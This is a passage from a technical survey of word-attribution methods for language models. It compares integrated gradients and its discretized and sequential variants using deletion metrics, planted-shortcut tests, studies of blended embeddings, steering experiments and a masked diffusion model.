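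The best argument for deletion metrics is that they measure something people care about. Someone who asks whether a classifier depends on the word "brilliant" may want to know what it would predict without that word. Deleting the word shows this, no matter how odd the remaining sentence is.

This argument works best for models that have learned to handle missing words. Hase and colleagues' objection is much weaker for the diffusion language model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which was trained on masked texts. BERT's pretraining also included mask tokens, but its fine-tuning for sentiment usually did not.

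Redundant words raise a different difficulty. Zhou and Shah give the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", where removing any one of the three adjectives barely affects the prediction. Suppose that these adjectives appear in a review of 15 tokens, and that the probability of a positive prediction depends on them as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Adjectives left | Probability |
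|---|---|
| All three | 0.98 |
| Two | 0.97 |
| One | 0.90 |
| None | 0.50 |

Each adjective has a leave-one-out score of 0.01. If masking "movie" or either of two other ordinary words lowers the probability by 0.02 because the sentence becomes awkward, leave-one-out ranks those three words above all the adjectives. The top 20% of 15 tokens is three tokens, so the three ordinary words would be removed, which lowers the probability by about 0.06. Removing the three adjectives instead lowers it by 0.48. Shapley values would divide the 0.48 among the adjectives, giving each about 0.16, and rank them first.

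Comprehensiveness gives a sensible score here only because the cutoff is large enough to remove all three adjectives. If the review had ten words of praise, removing any three would leave seven, and every ranking would score badly. The effect of deleting a word depends on which other words are already missing. Faithfulness can legitimately mean this effect, but only once we have specified which words are deleted together and how many.

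Aghababaei and colleagues found that SIG's advantage over IG disappeared beyond about ten tokens, but Enguehard found that SIG kept most of its advantage on the long IMDB reviews. Longer texts have more room for redundancy, which might reduce SIG's advantage, but this fits only the first result. The two studies used different models and baselines, so redundancy may not be the explanation.

### Scores that rise because more words survive

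Some newer metrics don't use a fixed cutoff. They keep each word's embedding with a probability equal to the word's score and otherwise set it to zero. If the scores are good, the kept words should be enough to preserve the prediction. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found that these metrics can favor a method merely because its scores are high on average. If the scores for a 100-word text average 0.4, about 40 words are kept, but if they average 0.1, only about 10 are, so the model sees much less of the text.

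They showed the problem with a Llama model on IMDB reviews. The sufficiency score below is 0 if the remaining words preserve the prediction no better than an all-zero input, and 1 if they preserve it perfectly.

| Method | Average number of surviving words | Sufficiency score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| IG | 18 | 0.089 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Value Zeroing measures the effect of zeroing a token's representation inside the network. Although random scores contain no information about the model, they did better than IG because more than four times as many words remained.

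Huang and Chan's remedy is to raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$ before the test. For scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ between 0 and 1, they choose $\alpha$ so that

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $\pi$ is the share of words that should survive on average. Suppose that four words have scores of 0.81, 0.49, 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.375, and that $\pi$ is 0.55. With $\alpha = ½$, the scores become 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.55. The ranking stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and compare the areas under the resulting curves.

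With equal numbers of surviving words, IG beat random scores on sufficiency by 0.08 on one of Huang and Chan's two main models and by 0.09 on the other, averaged over five datasets. On the matching test of comprehensiveness, which tends to remove the high-scoring words, IG beat random scores on one model and tied with them on the other, with an average of 0.499. Even the methods that beat random scores generally did so only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan acknowledge that zeroing embeddings still produces inputs unlike natural text, so their remedy equalizes the number of surviving words but does not answer the objection of Hase and colleagues.

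The benchmark used for DIG and SIG doesn't have this bias, because it removes or keeps 20% of the words for every method. But the bias may affect Ghasemi Madani and colleagues' tests on left-to-right models, which also hid parts of embeddings in proportion to the scores. SIG did worse than occlusion in those tests, although the exact scores of the two methods are equal under the same settings. If the two sets of scores had different averages, the tests would have left different amounts of text visible, which could explain part of the gap. Huang and Chan did not include DIG or SIG in their comparison.

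### Tests with planted shortcuts

To avoid relying on deletion, researchers can train a model in a way that makes the important words known in advance. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, do this by planting a shortcut in the training data, a simple rule that gives away the label. They add new tokens to the vocabulary, insert them into copies of real texts, and set the labels of these copies according to one of three rules:

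- **Single token:** one of two special tokens determines the label.
- **Token in context:** the special token determines the label only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** two special tokens are present, and their order determines the label.

The altered copies make each dataset 20% larger. For the rules that need two tokens, Bastings and colleagues also insert single special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the model can't rely on one token alone.

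They then checked that the models had learned the rules. On test sets where every text contained a shortcut, models trained with the altered data were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained only on the original data were 50% accurate, which is chance. The models trained with the altered data must therefore rely on the shortcut tokens in these texts, so a faithful method should rank those tokens first. Precision is the share of a method's top-ranked tokens that are shortcut tokens, counting the top token for the single-token rule and the top two for the other rules.

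The table gives the results for BERT, averaged over SST2, IMDB and a dataset of toxic comments. The IG rows use the logit as the output.

| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, padding baseline | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| IG, mask baseline | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| LIME, 3,000 masked versions | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
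| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The mask token was again a much better baseline than padding, which confirms Enguehard's finding in a test that deletes no words. Increasing the number of interpolation points from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference, but the choice of output mattered. With the mask baseline and 1,000 points, IG's average precision was 0.65 for the logit and 0.46 for the probability.

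The best method on BERT scores each word by the length (L2 norm) of its gradient at the real sentence, without using a path. Lengths are never negative, so these scores can't show whether a word supports or opposes the prediction. The method also did much worse on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word, where its precision was about 0.5 on the two-token rules. IG averaged between 0.82 and 0.88 on the LSTM over all the rules, depending on the baseline. A method that finds shortcuts in one type of model may therefore miss them in another. All these results come from a single training run per model.

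Bastings and colleagues tested neither DIG nor SIG. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, compares a new method based on attention heads with IG and LIME, but not with DIG or SIG. Enguehard's tint library contains DIG and SIG, three kinds of synthetic time series in which the important values are known, and metrics for comparing attributions with those values. The paper describing the library doesn't report any such comparison.

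Planted shortcuts would be a demanding test for SIG. The rule sets the label of an altered text regardless of its content, so in about half of cases the rest of the review supports the same label. Removing the shortcut may then leave the prediction unchanged, in which case SIG would give the special token a score near zero even though the model relies on it. Bastings and colleagues also ran a version in which the shortcut always contradicts the original label, which would avoid this problem. The methods they tested gave very similar results in both versions.

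In one test outside language where the causes were known, DIG beat IG on Niwarthana and colleagues' simulated patients when the genetic effects interacted. But realistic interpolation points are much easier to choose for genotypes than for text, because each position has only three possible values. The same kind of test on text would need no new data, since Bastings and colleagues have published their altered datasets and trained models.

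## How language models respond to embeddings between words

The tests of DIG and SIG described above compare final word scores, so they show little about how models behave at the interpolation points. Other researchers have examined those points more directly, by measuring gradients along IG's path in left-to-right models or by giving models blended embeddings and recording their answers.

### Large gradients near an all-zero input

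*Jacobian Scopes* introduces methods that score words using a single gradient at the real text, and compares them with IG and other methods. An appendix examines IG on a prompt that leads LLaMA-3.2, a left-to-right model from Meta, to describe a person as "liberal". The gradient at the real prompt highlighted "Columbia", a plausible clue. IG with an all-zero baseline instead gave disproportionately high scores to the first words of the prompt.

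The gradients near the all-zeros baseline were so large that they dominated the sum that produced those scores. About 1% of the way from the baseline to the real prompt, the gradients were concentrated on the earliest positions and shrank roughly exponentially with distance from the start of the prompt. Farther along the path, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients.

The paper attributes this pattern to attention sinks. In each attention layer of a transformer, every position collects information from other positions, and the weights it gives them must add up to 1, even if no earlier word is relevant. In that case, trained models tend to put the weight on the first few positions. Near the all-zero baseline, the word embeddings are almost identical, so the model has little besides position to base the weights on.

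Left-to-right attention may be a simpler contributing cause. Each position can use only itself and earlier positions, so the first word reaches the output by more routes than the last one. If a ten-word prompt passes through two attention layers in which every position weights all available words equally, the first word supplies 29% of what arrives at the last position and the tenth word supplies 1%, ignoring the connections that bypass attention. Early words would therefore have the largest gradients even without learned sinks. BERT reads in both directions and lacks this asymmetry, so the finding may not carry over to the models on which Sanyal and Ren tested discretized integrated gradients and Enguehard tested sequential integrated gradients.

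### Word scores from sums and from lengths

The paper's way of turning gradients into word scores may also make the problem look worse. It multiplies each coordinate's average gradient by the coordinate's displacement, as IG does, but then takes the length (L2 norm) of the resulting vector instead of summing its coordinates.

This matters because LLaMA models rescale each word's vector to a standard size before the first attention layer. That layer responds mainly to the direction of an embedding and hardly to its size. Take the function $F = x_1/\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$, which depends only on direction, and a word with embedding (3, 4). At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from zero, the gradient is

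$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\,(0.128,\ -0.096)$$

At 5% of the way to the real embedding ($\alpha = 0.05$), the gradient is 20 times as large as at the real embedding. Multiplying the gradient by the displacement gives $0.384/\alpha$ for one coordinate and $-0.384/\alpha$ for the other. These two products sum to zero at every interpolation point, but the vector they form has length 0.54 at the real embedding and 10.9 at $\alpha = 0.05$. Averaged over 20 evenly spaced points, the word would score 0 by the sum and 1.95 by the length.

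In a real LLaMA model, the cancellation would be only partial, because some connections bypass the rescaling and the model adds a small constant before dividing, which matters when embeddings are close to zero. Still, the large gradients might affect summed word scores less than they affect the paper's scores.

### Removing the top-ranked tokens

To test the rankings, the paper replaces the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measures how far the log-probability of the correct next token falls. It combines the three results into one number, where more negative is better. The test uses 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, a collection of stories whose last words are hard to guess without the whole passage, and 1,000 German texts with English translations. A second version uses padding instead of zeros.

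The most useful comparison is between IG and gradient × input. With a zero baseline and the same scoring by length, gradient × input is IG with only the last of its 20 interpolation points, so any difference between the two must come from the other 19. Each cell gives IG first and gradient × input second.

| Model | LAMBADA, zeros | Translation, zeros | LAMBADA, padding | Translation, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
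| LLaMA-3.2 1B | −1.19 / −1.28 | −1.04 / −1.04 | −1.36 / −1.61 | −1.27 / −1.46 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | −0.69 / −1.12 | −0.61 / −0.77 | −0.77 / −1.32 | −0.70 / −1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1.71 / −1.72 | −1.36 / −1.35 | −2.06 / −2.06 | −2.08 / −2.09 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.39 / −1.39 | −1.12 / −1.11 | −1.80 / −1.81 | −1.80 / −1.80 |
| Gemma-3 1B | −0.69 / −1.56 | −0.87 / −1.36 | −0.81 / −0.80 | −1.02 / −1.03 |
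| Gemma-3 4B | −1.50 / −1.70 | −1.34 / −1.17 | −0.51 / −0.51 | −0.42 / −0.43 |

On LLaMA-3.2 3B, the additional points clearly did harm. On LAMBADA, IG scored −0.69 and gradient × input scored −1.12, while removing random tokens scored −0.23. IG was also worse than gradient × input in the padding version. On the two Qwen models, the additional points made no difference in either version.

Gemma-3 4B is the exception on translation. When zeros replaced the removed tokens, IG did better than every other method, including the paper's own, the best of which scored −1.20. The paper suggests that Gemma-3's mix of local and full attention layers might be responsible. However, both IG's lead and its large deficit on Gemma-3 1B disappear when padding replaces the removed tokens, so both results seem to depend on how the test removes tokens. The padding version can't show which method works best on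 Gemma-3, because it hardly separates the gradient methods on these models. On Gemma-3 1B, all of them scored between −0.80 and −0.81 on LAMBADA.

### Is the baseline or the path at fault?

These results show that gradients at points between all-zero embeddings and the real text's embeddings can make IG's ranking worse, at least for LLaMA-3.2. They don't show that a nonlinear path would do better, because every IG run in the paper starts from zeros.

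DIG might even do worse from this baseline, because the long first step of its path would give large weight to the gradient at the all-zero input. SIG would avoid an all-zero input because only one word is near zero at a time, while the rest of the prompt stays intact.

One could isolate the baseline's effect by running IG on the same LLaMA model from several baselines, always along a straight line. One of these runs should keep the first token at its real value, which might preserve the attention sink. One could then isolate the path's effect by bending the path while keeping the baseline fixed. The only comparable evidence comes from BERT-type models, where Enguehard doubled IG's average comprehensiveness by switching the baseline from padding to the mask token and keeping the path straight. Left-to-right models like LLaMA have no mask token, so this remedy isn't available for them.

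An easier experiment would leave out the interpolation points nearest the baseline. The points in the ablation test start at 5%, so its scores exclude the extreme gradients at 1%. If IG improved when it started at 20% or 30%, the damage would come from the region around zero rather than from blended embeddings in general. The attributions would no longer add up to the full change in output, but this matters little for ranking words.

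### Blends of apples and bananas

Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, tested six left-to-right models on embeddings that lie on the straight line between the embeddings of two real words. The models were versions of Llama, Gemma, Phi and Mistral with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In one experiment, they asked whether a blend of "apples" and "bananas" is red. As the blend moved from apples to bananas, Llama 3's answer changed smoothly from yes to no. When they asked whether the blend is a fruit, the answer stayed yes throughout.

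Models sometimes gave an answer for a blend of two words that they gave for neither word alone. Several models gave red as the most common color of apples and yellow for bananas, but favored "green" midway between the two. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that the models treat the blend as a fruit of its own. But many apples and unripe bananas are green, so the blend may have strengthened an association that the two words share. When the researchers asked the models to repeat the blended word, no third word appeared.

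They then tested 50 pairs of objects with four yes/no questions each, moving from one object to the other in 40 steps. They left out the roughly 40% of cases where the two questions had different numbers of tokens. If a model simply interpolated between its two answers, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" would each stay between their values for the two real words. In 21% of cases, at least one probability went outside its range by 0.05 or more (10% for Gemma 2 and 32% for Llama 3). On average, the largest departure from the range was only 0.034.

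The answers also changed unevenly along the line. Marro and colleagues divided the steepest slope by the total range of the output, which gives 1 when the output changes at a constant rate over a line of length 1. The average was 6.2, so the output often changed quickly over a small part of the line. Makino and colleagues likewise found that IG's gradient can be large in a narrow stretch and close to zero elsewhere. A coarse grid could miss such a stretch even if the model responds sensibly to blends.

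Unusual model outputs for embeddings between words don't change a word's exact SIG score, because SIG moves one word at a time and the score depends only on the outputs at the two ends of the path. IG moves all the words at once, so unusual outputs along the path can shift attribution from one word to another.

These experiments make it harder to argue that blended embeddings are meaningless to language models, but they test a much easier case than IG's path. They blended pairs of related words and kept real words in the rest of the prompt. IG blends every word at once with a baseline that usually has no meaning. SIG is closer to the experiments because it leaves the other words unchanged, but it still blends the chosen word with a baseline rather than a related word.

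### Half a word without a blended embedding

Marro and colleagues also made words partly present without changing their embeddings. They gave each word a duration, normally 1, that scales the attention weight the word receives from other positions and sets how far the following words shift. They showed Llama 3 the word "apple" four times and asked how many fruits the sentence mentions. As they shortened the duration of the four words, the most likely answer fell from 4 to 1.

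In a set of 200 counting prompts, about 80% of which were usable, changing the duration produced an average of 2.9 different answers per prompt. A model that counted tokens regardless of duration would give only one.

This suggests another kind of path for attribution, which would lengthen each word's duration from 0 to 1. Each word would keep its own embedding throughout, and its duration would be its only coordinate. Marro and colleagues did not try this, and a word with a duration of 0.3 is also outside the model's training data. But unlike the zero vector, a duration of zero has an obvious meaning, because it removes the word.

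### Choosing words to steer with

If IG's interpolation points made its word scores very inaccurate, those scores should be of little use for changing a model's behavior. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) test this indirectly in *GRAINS* by using IG for steering, which means adding a vector to a model's internal activations while it generates text.

The method starts with 50 examples, each with a preferred and a dispreferred answer. It uses integrated gradients with five interpolation points to attribute the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities to individual words. For each answer, it selects the three words that most favor that answer, replaces them with the baseline, and records how the activations change in every layer. It then computes one steering vector per layer from these changes.

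Nguyen and colleagues repeated the procedure on Llama-3.1-8B with other ways of choosing words, to check how much the choice matters. SmoothGrad averages gradients over copies of the input with random noise added to the embeddings. The table gives accuracy in percent on tests of truthfulness (TruthfulQA), toxicity (Toxigen) and adherence to a given text (FaithEval).

| Choice of words | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | FaithEval | Average |
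|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.15 | 48.10 | 68.00 | 50.08 |
| Random words | 38.47 | 52.66 | 67.29 | 52.81 |
| Gradient at the real input | 41.68 | 55.28 | 69.12 | 55.36 |
| SmoothGrad | 45.06 | 58.32 | 71.13 | 58.17 |
| IG | 47.37 | 60.94 | 70.94 | 59.75 |

IG had the best average, although SmoothGrad did slightly better on FaithEval. The two best methods use gradients at embeddings that don't belong to any real word, and both beat the single gradient at the real input. *Jacobian Scopes* found the opposite on LLaMA-3.2.

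Several differences could explain the conflict. Nguyen and colleagues sum the coordinates and keep the sign, which may cancel some of the large gradients near zero. If their five points are evenly spaced and end at the real input, the first is 20% of the way from the baseline to the input. They also explain a difference between two answers instead of one logit, so any effect that shifts both answers equally cancels out.

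The experiment measures steering, not faithfulness. A group of words can give a useful steering vector even if the prediction depended more on other words, and random words also raised the average by 2.7 points. The comparison covers only one model and has no error bars, so IG's lead of 1.6 points over SmoothGrad may not be meaningful. Its lead of 6.9 points over random words is better evidence that the scores contain information about the model.

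### A model that learns from masked text

One way to handle unfamiliar inputs is to change the training instead of the path. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. During training, each word is replaced by the mask token with probability $t$, called the noise level, and the model learns to restore the missing words. The noise level varies, so the training texts range from nearly complete to almost fully masked.

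To score the words of a prompt, Guide Labs uses IG with the mask embedding as the baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* says the integration runs "along a path of states the model was trained on". Judging by the training objective and the pretraining recipe, this is true of the ends of the path but not of the points in between. Both the objective and the recipe replace whole words, so every position holds either a real word or a mask, never a blend of the two.

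Partial masking gives the model different inputs from partial blending, though the two sound alike. At a noise level of 0.7, training might mask every word in "the movie was good" except "was". At 30% of the way along its path, IG gives the model four vectors, each 30% word and 70% mask. These vectors are the average of all the masked versions at that noise level, but the model trains only on the individual versions.

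A network's output for an average input can differ from its average output. One example is the function $F = a^2b$ from the discussion of Shapley values, where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of two words. If each word is independently either fully present, with probability 0.3, or absent, both are present 9% of the time, so the average output is 0.09. The average input has both words at 30% strength, which gives an output of 0.027.

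Guide Labs' steering results are a reason for caution about blending a word with a mask. When the team added a concept's direction to the hidden states of a late pretraining checkpoint, text quality fell from 1.11 to 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 2. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the team steered toward them. The paper calls these additions out-of-distribution because they did not occur in training. By the same standard, such a blend is also out-of-distribution. It is a different kind of change and may be harmless, but this needs testing. The paper's four interpretability metrics all concern concepts, so none of them tests the word scores.

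The paper defines a word's attribution as the change in the logit when the mask token replaces the word, which is the leave-one-out score. But it measures attribution with IG, which gives a different number whenever words interact. The printed formula also interpolates the embedding of the word being scored without specifying what happens to the other embeddings. If those stay at their original values, the method is SIG, whose exact scores match the definition.

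Shapley values, which need no blended embeddings, have an equivalent form that resembles Steerling-8B's training procedure:

$$\phi_w = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\big[v(S_t \cup \{w\}) - v(S_t)\big]\,dt$$

Here $S_t$ is a random set that keeps each of the other words with probability $1-t$, and $v$ is the output with all remaining words masked. One would draw a noise level between 0 and 1, mask the other words at that rate, measure the effect of restoring $w$, and average over many draws. In Steerling-8B's mid-training, the shorter phase after pretraining, noise levels were drawn uniformly, but separately for each block of 64 tokens.

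### Few recent comparisons include DIG or SIG

Most of the newer work on generative models does not test DIG or SIG. *Jacobian Scopes* cites Sanyal and Ren but tests only ordinary IG. Nguyen and colleagues compare IG with SmoothGrad and plain gradients, and Guide Labs uses IG alone. Huang and Chan's study of left-to-right models also includes neither variant. Only Ghasemi Madani and colleagues include SIG in their comparison, and they found it worse than IG on two of three tasks.

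The computation required is one likely reason, especially for SIG on long prompts. It was also one of the two reasons Aghababaei and colleagues left out DIG in 2025.

Their other reason was DIG's inconsistent results on RoBERTa. They did not run DIG themselves but relied on the 2021 experiments, which used the padding baseline. DIG did better on RoBERTa in Enguehard's later runs with padding, where it had better comprehensiveness than IG on all three datasets. With the mask token as the baseline, however, IG was ahead on all three by at least 0.13, so a new test with that baseline would probably have led Aghababaei and colleagues to the same decision.
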